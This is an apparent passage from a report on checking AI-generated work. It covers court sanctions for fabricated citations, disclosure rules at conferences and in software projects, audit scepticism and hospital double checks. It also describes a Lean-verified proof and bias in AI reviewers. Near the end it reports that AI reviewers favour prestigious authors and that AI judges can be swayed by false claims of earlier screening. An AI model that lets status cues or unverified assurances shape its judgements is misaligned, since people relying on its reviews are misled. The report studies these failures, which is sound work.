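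This design still treats trust in a colleague as a single thing. To separate the presumptions of good faith, competence and diligence, the researchers could give three groups of reviewers different descriptions of an unfamiliar author, each weakening one presumption. The first group might read that the author stands to gain personally from the outcome, the second that the author is new to this area of law, and the third that the author finished the draft in a hurry and has not reread it. If only the third description led reviewers to check the sources, that would be good evidence that they normally rely on presumed diligence.

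A useful version would need many participants. Suppose reviewers find a hidden error 30% of the time in a stranger's work and 20% of the time in a colleague's. The usual formula for the number needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.2, this gives about 290 reviewers per group, or 580 in all. Researchers could use the same 580 people to measure the effect of workload, since the experiment varies name and workload independently. They would need roughly 2,300 reviewers to show that the effect of a colleague's name is ten percentage points larger under pressure than without it. Few law firms or software companies could supply that many, so researchers would probably have to combine several workplaces or give each reviewer several documents.

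Reviewers who know they are in an experiment may be more careful than usual. One group in the 1998 trial did not know it was in a study, and it did not differ significantly from the others. That is mildly reassuring, but lawyers who have read about sanctions for false citations might behave differently if they suspected a test.

### Putting a price on an awkward question

The rule for when a check is worthwhile includes the social harm of appearing to distrust a colleague, but the experiments above do not measure that harm. Researchers could estimate it by letting reviewers choose between asking and searching.

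Suppose a reviewer needs a copy of a cited case. Finding it takes ten minutes, which costs $25 at $150 an hour, but a one-line message would bring a link to the court's own copy almost immediately. Half the reviewers can send that message to the author, and the other half can send it to a librarian, whom they can ask without accusing anyone. If 70% of reviewers would write to the librarian and only 40% to the author, then about 30% would rather lose $25 worth of time than ask the author.

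Varying the length of the search would show how it affects that share. The researchers could also vary whether the author is senior or junior to the reviewer, and whether the rest of the team can see the message. Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness predicts that reviewers would accept the longest search to avoid questioning a senior colleague. Another group could have a firm rule that every reviewer requests every source. If courtesy is the obstacle, reviewers in that group should be almost as willing to write to the author as to the librarian.

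Reviewers might also avoid the author because they expect a slow answer or worry that the author will send something unreliable, as when LoDuca gave the court incomplete texts of cases that did not exist. Telling reviewers that both people will reply equally quickly and send a link to an official source would remove most of that difference. The experiment would also have to record how many reviewers neither ask nor search, since the awkwardness of asking does the most damage when it leads them to skip the check.

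## Rules that assign the duty to check or disclose

Courts, conferences and software projects have written rules about AI-generated work without waiting for such experiments. Some rules hold the signer responsible for errors, some expect a particular person to check, and others require authors to disclose that they used AI. In the earlier inequality, p × L > c + s, a fine raises L, the reviewer's loss when an error gets through, while a disclosure rule should correct p, the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error. A fine has little effect on a reviewer who is sure that a colleague has checked everything, because that reviewer's p is close to zero.

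### A duty that stays with the signer

A non-delegable duty stays with the person who signs, even if that person asked someone else to do the checking. The judge in *Lexos* relied on this duty to sanction lawyers who had never opened the brief. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a similar ruling in *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, an Arizona employment case. The plaintiff's lawyers claimed that a law clerk had filed an earlier version of a brief by mistake. In March 2026 the federal court held that lawyers must read the cases they cite and review their subordinates' work before filing. It ordered the lawyers and their firms to pay the defendant's fees for finding the fabricated citations and seeking sanctions.

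This duty removes an excuse, but it gives a signer no information about how likely a colleague's draft is to be wrong. In the earlier invented example, looking up a citation costs $25. A signer who assumes that a colleague researched by hand puts the chance of a false citation at 0.1%, so checking is worthwhile only if a false one would cost the signer more than $25,000. A signer who knows that a model supplied the citation and nobody looked it up puts the chance at 2%, which lowers that threshold to $1,250. The fines in *Lexos* ran from $1,000 to $5,000. On these numbers, most of those fines are large enough to give the second signer a reason to check, but none is large enough for the first.

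Damage to a lawyer's reputation can be far worse than the fine. Other lawyers who read about sanctions may also come to expect false citations. But judges do not always impose sanctions. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes *Hall v. Academy Charter School*, in which a clerk drafted a brief with generative AI and no lawyer checked its citations. The judge imposed no sanction, because the lawyer's husband had died suddenly and there was no evidence of bad faith.

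Law firms' internal rules have the same problem. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell told a New York bankruptcy court that it had comprehensive AI policies and training, but that the people preparing an emergency motion had not followed them. The opposing lawyers had pointed out the errors in the motion, according to Barago.

### Certificates of checking

In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first standing order on AI in court filings. Hundreds of US judges have since adopted their own rules or guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig. The New York versions differ a good deal.

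| Judge or court | Who must act | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Arlene Lindsay, federal | Anyone who used AI to prepare a filing | Disclosure, and a certificate that they checked the AI-drafted parts, including citations |
| Vernon Broderick, federal | A party that used generative AI | Disclosure, plus a certificate of review if the tool drafted text, but not if it only did research |
| John Cronan, federal | Every lawyer who signs an AI-assisted filing | A certificate on whether there was a personal accuracy review, with the steps in detail |
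| Nancy Bannon, state | One lawyer or self-represented party, for all motion, hearing and trial papers | A certificate that no generative AI drafted the papers, or that someone reviewed everything it generated |
| Federal bankruptcy court, Manhattan | Nobody in particular | Nothing extra; the rule reminds litigants to verify generated content |

Under Broderick's exception for research, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for authorities and then writes the argument by hand must still disclose the tool and comply with Rule 11, but does not have to certify a review. This gap is important because the chatbot's false citations can end up in the brief.

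Cronan's rule does the most to stop signers from relying on one another. A lawyer who had read a brief only for its flow, as Peter LoDuca did in *Mata*, would have to tell the judge so or lie. But the rule applies only to AI-assisted filings, and a signer may not know that AI was used. Seth's co-signers in *Lexos* did not know that he had used ChatGPT, so they would have seen no need for a certificate.

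Bannon's rule also covers filings prepared without AI, so the certifying lawyer has a reason to ask every drafter about AI use without accusing anyone. Asking can correct a false assumption before anyone signs. But the certificate may rest on nothing more than the drafter's answer. In *Lifetime Well*, the supervising lawyer had asked her clerk to double-check the citations and received an assurance that proved worthless.

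### Joint fines and a named checker

A court can also fine everyone who signed. The volunteer's dilemma gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose five lawyers sign a brief and a check is worth ten times the effort it takes to each of them, so c/b is 0.1. As in the earlier table, each then abstains 56% of the time, and the chance that nobody checks is 5.6%. If joint fines make the check ten times as valuable to each signer, c/b falls to 0.01, each abstains 32% of the time, and the chance that nobody checks falls to 0.3%.

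That would be a large improvement, but each signer may still wait for another to check. The average number of checks rises from about 2.2 to 3.4, although one would be enough. Larger fines also strengthen each signer's presumption that the others are diligent. In this equilibrium, the probability that none of the other four checks equals c/b, so a signer's confidence that somebody else has checked rises from 90% to 99%. Signers who still check do so to avoid the larger fine in the remaining 1% of cases.

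The fines needed are also large. Checking forty authorities at $25 each costs $1,000, so a ratio of 0.01 requires each signer to expect to lose $100,000 by leaving the brief unchecked. Even if an unchecked brief were certain to contain a false citation and the judge were certain to find it, the heaviest fine in *Lexos* would lower the ratio only to 0.2, and the rest of the $100,000 would have to come from damage to the signer's reputation.

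Naming one checker in advance removes the waiting, since everyone knows whose job it is. But if that lawyer falls ill, runs out of time or forgets on 5% of briefs, those briefs go unchecked, about as many as in the example before the joint fines. Two named checkers who each fail 5% of the time would both fail on only 0.25% of briefs, if their failures are independent. They would do about two checks per brief instead of 3.4. The second checker would have to open the sources without relying on the first, and neither should be the drafter, as Seth was in *Lexos*.

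### Checking the other side's citations

US courts increasingly expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeals court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 for briefs with fabricated citations and quotations. The court found the appeal frivolous but refused to award attorney fees to the winning side. According to ABA Journal, the winning lawyers had not reported the fabrications to the court and seemed to have learned of them only from its order to show cause.

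Two months later, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations to nonexistent cases. The court wrote that lawyers must answer each other's arguments, which includes "a basic cite-check", and that the court should not be the last line of defence against fictional cases. It did not sanction this lawyer, because he had not cited any nonexistent cases himself.

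UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* explains that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but have no general duty to investigate every filing by an opponent. Courts still ask why they didn't check. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a 2026 appeal over a fall on a loose brick, the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases in the injured woman's brief and ten others that misrepresented the law. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but concentrated on the part about the city, which suggests a narrow view of her task more than trust in her opponent. Judge Hector LaSalle told the lawyers that "there's an element of trust" in the profession and that the court tried to give them the benefit of the doubt, but he was dismayed that nobody on the other side had checked.

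Thomas Wilkinson, the ethics committee member, sees a "slippery slope" in sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate. He argues that the duties in Rule 11 and the professional conduct rules should not apply to someone who neither signed the false filing nor misled the court. Extending those duties would also make clients pay to correct the other side's research.

April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these decisions, answers that representing a client properly already includes reading the cases an opponent relies on. Her reply is persuasive for the cases central to a dispute, because a lawyer who reads them to prepare a response learns without extra work whether they exist. It is weaker for a string of citations on a minor point. The courts in *Noland* and *Nuvola* did not go as far as Wilkinson fears, since both declined to punish the opposing lawyers, though losing a fee award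 can still hurt a client who did nothing wrong.

Courts can also reward checking by awarding fees. Barago reports that in *Williams v. Honl* an Oregon appeals court awarded just over $8,000 to a side that had identified false citations in its opponent's brief. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York federal court refused fees to a defendant who raised the fabrications only after others had found them. Such awards cannot cover checks that find nothing. If a lookup costs $25 and 2% of an opponent's citations are false, a lawyer spends an average of $1,250 for each false citation found.

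Of the rules that work through liability, this one does most to change what lawyers assume. Barago writes that "there is no room to assume" an opponent's authority exists. The rule also causes little social friction, because opponents expect to have their arguments tested. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a co-defendant's lawyers privately sent Affable's lawyer a list of false citations and asked for a correction. They told the court only after he did nothing. After further AI-generated filings and untruthful answers at a hearing, the judge entered default judgment against Affable.

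### Declarations at a conference

Disclosure rules are the most direct attempt to correct what reviewers presume. For its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view, the machine learning conference NeurIPS required authors to write substantially all of the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. They also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. NeurIPS (2026) then ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a paper into passages and calculates the share that look AI-generated. In the first scan, 273 of 969 papers scored 100%. The organisers concluded they could not rely on authors' declarations.

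After testing the detector further, they rejected 178 papers without review and asked the authors of another 123 to prove that they had complied.

| Detector score | Further condition | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 0.8 or more | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers with at least one scoring this high | Rejected | 79 |
| 0.5 or more | Authors denied using AI or left out the declaration | Rejected | 22 |
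| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | Rejected unless authors proved compliance | 123 |

The 0.5 threshold made hiding AI use riskier than disclosing it. An author whose paper scored 0.6 would normally stay in the conference after admitting some AI use, but not after denying it. On appeal, the organisers no longer presumed diligence. Authors had to supply a version history showing that they had developed the substance before the AI edited the text and had verified the result afterwards.

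The approach depends on the detector. None of the 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT appeared, scored 50% or more, which suggests false alarms are rare. But the organisers tested particular uses, such as proofreading and full AI drafting, on only ten text samples. The detector also identifies AI writing rather than mistakes, so it would pass a human-written paper with a fake reference and could fail an accurate paper drafted by a model.

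A rule can also penalise the error itself. The organisers of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, announced in November 2025 that they would reject papers with hallucinated references and treat the references as breaches of the code of ethics. The penalty applies whether or not authors disclose their use of AI, so it gives honest authors no reason to hide that use.

### What open-source projects ask of contributors

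Most software projects with AI policies allow AI but attach conditions. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found 118 policies among 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of these, 51% required disclosure and 74% required a person to oversee the contribution. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies in a larger study. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code and 14.9% forbade it, while 48.8% required disclosure and 43.4% explicitly made the human contributor accountable. They found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 popular projects they searched, or about 12%.

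Contributors may struggle to tell what they have to disclose, because many policies require disclosure only for "significant" or "substantial" AI use. The project behind Godot, a tool for making video games, presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. Kornia, a computer vision project, asks contributors to label their work as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and promises not to punish anyone for confusing the last two, which can be hard to tell apart.

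Some projects have tightened existing rules. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) traces the history of the "Generated-by" label, which the Apache Software Foundation recommended in 2023 as a voluntary note in the record of a change. OpenInfra, another open-source foundation, made the label compulsory in 2025, added an "Assisted-by" label for lighter use of AI, and told reviewers to verify the disclosure.

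Other projects make submitters responsible for their code instead of requiring them to label AI use. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove tags that name an AI as co-author and to take full ownership of every line. In August 2026, developers of the Debian operating system voted to encourage disclosure without requiring it. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* observes that Debian reviewers have the same evidence they had a year earlier, which is the change itself. The submitter is still responsible for quality, but a reviewer who presumes that a colleague wrote and understood the code has no new reason to doubt it.

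### When honesty brings extra scrutiny

Many projects want disclosure so that reviewers can look more closely. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes a warning in the policy of Spec Kit, a GitHub project, that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". The study also notes that contributors may worry about unequal treatment, and that many projects therefore add assurances that they are not policing the use of tools.

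The developers of GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, argued over a disclosure rule in July 2026. Simon Peyton Jones, one of its leading developers, had drafted a policy that asked contributors to acknowledge AI-generated material. Julian Ospald defended the request on the grounds that collaboration in a large project depends on trust. Reviewers know that Peyton Jones understands the simplifier, a part of the compiler, and they take that into account when they read his changes to it. If he had a language model rewrite it, they would find it harder to tell how much effort had gone into each part. Ospald wanted disclosure so that reviewers would know when to suspend the presumption of diligence they normally apply to a colleague they know.

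Moritz Angermann (2026) replied that the proposal punished honesty. A contributor who discloses AI use gets a stricter review, while one who hides it gets an ordinary review unless somebody finds out. A contributor who used no AI also gets an ordinary review but may still face accusations. Members of the project behind mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, had raised the same worry a year earlier. In a discussion of how to treat AI-assisted contributions, Voss warned that putting them at a disadvantage would encourage people to lie (Voss and Henson, 2025).

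If only self-interest counted, an author would disclose when

e < d × F

where e is the cost to the author of the extra scrutiny, d is the chance that someone discovers concealed AI use, and F is the cost of being caught. Suppose the stricter review costs an author $200 in time and delay, and reviewers discover one concealment in twenty. F then has to exceed $4,000. For a stranger who can open a new account, it may be close to zero. For an established developer it could be much higher, which suggests that disclosure rules work best on the people whom reviewers already know.

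Many contributors disclose because they think it right, and the most scrupulous may disclose too much. Angermann wrote that, because he could not prove to himself that no AI had helped him, he would declare AI use to be on the safe side and accept second-class status. Peyton Jones explained that contributors needed to acknowledge only AI-generated material they were asking others to examine, not AI use to explore the code or find mistakes. That reduces the burden on careful contributors, but they must still decide what to report.

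Another developer, replying to Peyton Jones's revised draft (2026), wanted to drop the declaration. They argued that the policy already required contributors to understand every line, and that anyone willing to evade that duty could also leave out the declaration. Disclosure cannot catch evaders, but it can help when a contributor sincerely but mistakenly believes that they understand a generated change. If they note which part the model wrote, the reviewer knows where to test their understanding.

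Ospald and Angermann proposed *A shared statement on our environment in the face of LLMs*, which would require contributors to label AI-generated content clearly and allow the project to reject unlabelled work. They justified the label partly as a courtesy to people who would rather not deal with such content. A label with that purpose need not lead to stricter review. The threat of rejection raises F, but d stays low as long as reviewers cannot reliably recognise AI-written code.

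Academic authors have similar reasons to say little. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that the stigma of disclosure is immediate, whatever the work's eventual merit, and discourages honesty most where the work might be important. Authors can satisfy a disclosure rule without lying by using vague wording. Researchers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) described disclosure as an honour system that nobody verifies, and worried that a phrase such as "used to improve grammar" could hide much heavier use. AI reviewers create a similar incentive. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no penalty for admitting AI assistance, but every AI reviewer tested marked down papers disclosed as entirely the work of AI.

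Public records suggest that few contributors disclose AI use. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight scientific Python projects that ask for disclosure. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 included a disclosure. The figure does not measure concealment, since nobody knows how many of the other pull requests involved AI.

Partial disclosure can mislead reviewers who treat a missing label as a sign of human work. Suppose AI wrote 40 of 100 pull requests, and only 20 of those 40 are labelled. AI then wrote 20 of the 80 unlabelled requests, or 25%. Without a disclosure rule, a reviewer might assume a 40% chance that AI wrote any given request. With the rule, that reviewer may wrongly assume the chance is near zero for unlabelled requests and check them less.

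### Whether the rules have reduced errors

There is little evidence that any of these rules has made errors rarer. Court cases kept coming as some penalties grew. The lawyers in *Mata* paid $5,000 in 2023 and the firms in *Lacey* paid $31,100 in 2025, yet Charlotin's database roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and October 2026. AI use was also growing, though, and the increase might have been larger without the fines. Many entries also involve people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose.

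Greenberg Traurig lists the New York certification rules but gives no figures on their effects. Researchers could measure those effects, because federal courts generally assign cases to judges at random and judges in the same courthouse have different rules. They would have to search all the filings for false citations rather than count the ones judges notice, since a judge who requires certificates may also be quicker to notice them. Software could do most of the searching. If 1% of briefs normally contain a false citation and a rule halves that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs filed before judges with the rule and the same number before judges without it, based on the standard sample-size formula.

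At NeurIPS, requiring authors to attest that they had written their own position papers did not prevent heavy AI use. The share of position papers with a detector score of 100% rose from 8.2% in 2025 to 28.2% in 2026, when the requirement was new. AI writing was also spreading in the track for datasets and evaluations, where the share of papers scoring at least 90% rose from 0.8% to 9.3%. The rejections came after authors had submitted, so any deterrent effect would appear only in later years, and it might reduce AI writing without reducing errors.

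In software, many policies are too new to judge. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated policy files, 84 of them created in 2026, and found that maintainers had already revised about half of the 92. The most common penalties in the policies they studied are closing pull requests and banning users, but the researchers leave to future work whether these penalties reduce poor work without driving away legitimate contributors.

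## Checks applied to everyone

Authors who disclose AI use can expect a stricter review than those who keep quiet, and a colleague who asks whether they read their sources may seem to be accusing them. Checking every piece of work reduces both problems. In the threshold rule, it brings s, the social harm of seeming to distrust the author, close to zero. It doesn't reduce c, the resources a check takes, so an organisation still has to decide how much of each document to check. It also has to keep people attentive when checks nearly always find nothing.

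### How many references to open

The simplest routine check is a spot check, in which a reviewer opens a few references picked at random from every document. Suppose a document has n references, m of them are defective, and the reviewer opens k. The chance of finding at least one defective reference is

P = 1 − C(n − m, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only sound references.

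The brief in *Lacey* had 27 citations, of which about 9 were defective. A reviewer who checked five at random would have had about an 89% chance of finding at least one defective citation. If a paper has 2 fakes among 40 references, checking five at random gives a 24% chance of finding a fake.

| Document | References | Defective | Chance of a find with 5 opened | Number to open for a 95% chance |
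|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Al-Haroun* | 45 | 18 | 93% | 6 |
| *Lacey* | 27 | 9 | 89% | 7 |
| Paper with two fakes | 40 | 2 | 24% | 31 |
| Paper with one fake | 40 | 1 | 12.5% | 38 |

At ten minutes per lookup, five references take less than an hour and 31 take more than five hours.

The sample has to be random. Reviewers who check the references they recognise will mostly pick much-cited works, which language models are most likely to get right. If the sample turns up a bad citation, the reviewer should check all the others too. Checking five citations in *Lacey* would have caught only one or two of the nine bad ones on average, and the lawyers there fixed only the errors that had been pointed out to them, leaving others in place.

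Spot checks reveal more about a person's habits than about any one document. If an author leaves two fakes in each of ten 40-reference papers, and someone opens five references in each paper, the chance of catching at least one fake is 93%. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) proposes that conferences audit a random subset of accepted papers for a similar reason. Authors who know they may be audited have less to gain from claims that would not survive an audit. The results could appear as addenda, which would correct the record without punishing anyone.

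Checking a sample of citations is enough when the question is whether anybody checked the list, or when one leftover error would do little harm. In a court brief, every citation needs checking because a single invented case can lead to a sanction. Software can do much of that work.

### What software can clear

RefChecker is cheap enough to run on every reference instead of a sample. Russinovich and colleagues released its code so that others could use it routinely before publication. An author who runs it privately can correct a false reference before a colleague sees the draft, so nobody else has to point out the error. A conference could also send every author the same automatic report.

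People still have to look at whatever the software flags, because many flags are false alarms. They should ask the author for a link to the source and let the author reply before anyone draws conclusions.

Existence checks also miss real sources that do not support the claim. In *Landberg*, most of the defective citations misrepresented the law without inventing a case, so an existence check would have caught only about a quarter of them. A clean report could even make review less reliable if reviewers took it to mean that somebody had read the sources.

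Much of the work in reading a source is finding the relevant passage. Authors could help by giving the page and sentence behind each important claim. You et al. suggest that an AI assistant could draw up this list, which they call a claim-evidence map. The assistant may link a claim to the wrong passage, but a reader can spot that error quickly. If a map cuts each check from ten minutes to two, a reviewer can check 25 claims in the time five take now.

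### Auditors who must doubt every client

International standards require company auditors to show professional scepticism, an attitude that includes "a questioning mind" and a critical assessment of evidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes these standards, recently revised the one on fraud.

The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) requires auditors to carry out some checks whatever they think of the client. They must treat managers overriding the company's controls as a fraud risk, and test ledger entries, however unlikely they think an override is. They start by presuming that the revenue figures carry a risk of fraud. They must also vary their tests unpredictably. Every client gets the same treatment, so a finance director has little reason to take it personally.

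The revision also removed two passages about trust. The first told auditors to stay sceptical despite their past experience of managers' honesty. The IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), a staff paper, explains that even mentioning this experience might weaken scepticism, and that auditors should approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". LoDuca did the opposite in *Mata* when he relied on 25 years with a colleague. The second passage allowed auditors to accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. That principle remains in a more general standard, so auditors may still presume that an ordinary invoice is real.

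The revised standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether it works. Earlier research suggests that requiring auditors to be sceptical does not guarantee that they will be. IFAC, the international accountants' federation, summarises a study by Brazel and colleagues in which supervisors rated auditors who had investigated an inconsistency. Supervisors rewarded those who found a misstatement but gave significantly lower ratings to those who found an innocent explanation, even when the supervisors had approved the extra work.

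Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found in *Do rewards encourage professional skepticism?* that rewarding these fruitless checks can backfire. A working paper of the same title describes their experiment with 112 audit seniors. The seniors read that they had recently pursued a reasonable doubt that came to nothing. Half then received a good evaluation and half a middling one. Next they examined a client whose sales were growing although other measures, such as its number of customers, were falling. The rewarded seniors tended to see their evaluation as better than they could expect next time, and this made them less willing to investigate. They recognised severe warning signs but did not act on them. Scepticism did increase when a supervisor rewarded such checks consistently.

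Citation checks have the same problem because most of them find nothing wrong. Even if a model supplied every citation and 2% were false, as in the earlier invented example, 98 lookups in 100 would find a sound citation. A firm that praises only the lawyer who catches a fake gives everyone else a reason to stop checking. It would do better to treat all lookups as ordinary billable work, whatever they find.

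Companies mostly learn of fraud from tips. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners examined 2,402 cases for its 2026 report, and according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*, tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audits, the next most common method. That comparison covers companies' own auditors, not the outside auditors covered by the standard, but it still suggests a difference between fraud and hallucinated citations. Someone usually knows about a fraud and can report it, whereas when an honest author believes in a false citation, nobody knows it is false until somebody checks.

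### Double checks on hospital wards

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, the second nurse works from the original order without knowing what the first nurse concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the expected dose.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A double check was required for 3,563 of those doses.

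| Compulsory double checks | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |

Nurses followed the rule almost all the time, but the compulsory checks had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error with a check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The result is evidence against primed checks only, because there were too few independent checks (36) to show whether those work.

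Optional checks looked better. Nurses chose to double-check 26% of the doses for which no rule required it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses who ask for a check may be more careful in general. They may also have a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse a reason to look closely. That reason is missing when the first nurse only needs a signature.

Other studies describe how the second signature becomes a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, calls primed checking "performative at best". One nurse there asked why anyone should repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

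*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found most of the causes this report has considered for lawyers and programmers. Nurses skipped checks when they were busy or could not find a colleague. In one study they were more likely to check when they had less confidence in the other nurse. Junior nurses also hesitated to ask senior ones for a required check because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. A compulsory check therefore does not always bring s to zero, especially if the junior still has to ask for it.

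Training alone did not overcome these obstacles. In a Malaysian newborn unit, second-nurse checks of dose calculations fell from 79% to 5% after a programme of lectures and posters, mainly because nurses could not find a free colleague or did not want to interrupt one. A US children's hospital had more success when it added a two-person check of infusion pumps to an existing pause before procedures, alongside training and regular feedback. Compliance rose from 0% to 90%, and the checks caught four pump programming errors.

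The overall evidence that double checking reduces medication errors is thin. Koyama and colleagues' systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies. Three were of good quality, and only one of those linked double checks to fewer errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but judiciously.

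*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborns. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. The sixfold gap therefore probably reflects some other difference between the units, such as how willingly staff report errors, rather than a benefit of checking everything.

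A check of a legal brief can be primed or independent. A partner who reads "the court held that notice was sufficient" before opening the case expects that holding and may read it into the case. For a more independent check, the partner would give a colleague only the citation and the legal question. The colleague would write down what the case decides before comparing that note with the brief.

### A proof that did not depend on its author

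In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do the checking. In the proof-writing language Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers.

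People announce proofs of this hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out. Alpöge's came without a paper, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the checks followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the announcement:

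1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does the code prove that exact statement? Two independent tools compared the final theorem with the standard version and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

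In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) searched the files for hidden assumptions and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Question 1 needs the most human judgement. If a mistake in the definitions meant that no zero counted as non-trivial, Lean would accept a proof that all non-trivial zeros lie on the line, but the theorem would be true only because no zero met the definition. Alpöge could not have adjusted the definitions to suit the proof, because other people had already put the statement into Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Loeffler and Stoll had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

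Alpöge's standing as a serious number theorist helped the proof get attention, but mathematicians did not need to trust him or Claude to accept it. Not having to rely on trust also lets strangers collaborate. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that mathematicians like being able to work together "even with people that they never met before". The checks show that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians still have to work out why, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Alpöge.

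Computers can check few other kinds of work in this way. Somebody must state the claim in a language with exact rules and give the computer the whole argument. Such a language cannot settle whether a precedent supports a client, and no program can verify from a manuscript that 212 patients took part in a trial. Software comes closest, because programmers can prove that code meets a formal specification, but people must still confirm that the specification describes what users need.

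You and colleagues express the difference by dividing the cost of a check, c, by κ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how decisive the evidence is. A $1,000 check that settles the matter (κ = 1) has an effective cost of $1,000, while a $300 check with a κ of 0.2 has an effective cost of $1,500. Proofs can be expensive to check, but a completed check leaves little to dispute.

### AI reviewers that defer to status

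Recent experiments show that an author's status can also influence AI reviewers. *When AI reviews science* (2026) tested two models on identical papers and varied one sentence in the instructions, which attributed the paper either to a world-leading lab or to a lesser-known institution. The prestigious label raised scores by an average of 0.25 points, and the lesser-known one lowered them by more.

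*Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that models also gave higher ratings to senior authors and those with stronger publication records. Some preferences appeared in the models' reasoning but not in their final scores. In a few tests the models over-corrected and favoured authors from lower-ranked institutions. Newer models have since replaced many of those in the 2025 studies and may behave differently.

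These biases matter even if people make the final decision. *Prestige over merit* (2025) notes that in a randomised trial at the ICLR 2025 conference, 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after receiving AI feedback. A model biased toward famous institutions could pass that bias on to referees who cannot see the authors' names but whose AI tools can.

AI judges can also behave as if they presume diligence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that could inspect the evidence themselves. A false claim that someone had already screened the work could still change their verdict. The K&L Gates associate in *Lacey* made a similar mistake when he believed somebody at the other firm had checked the outline.

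Models may also miss the faults that a referee most needs to catch. You et al. cite Dycke and Gurevych (2025), who found that programs that write reviews were largely insensitive to faulty reasoning. They also describe an AI assistant at NeurIPS 2024 that helped authors complete a checklist. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could satisfy it with invented justifications.

Some of this is easier to fix in a model than in a person, because software can remove names, institutions and assurances of earlier checks before the model reads a paper, whereas a partner cannot forget who wrote a draft. But removing these cues would not help the model recognise a bad argument.

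### Using AI to gather evidence

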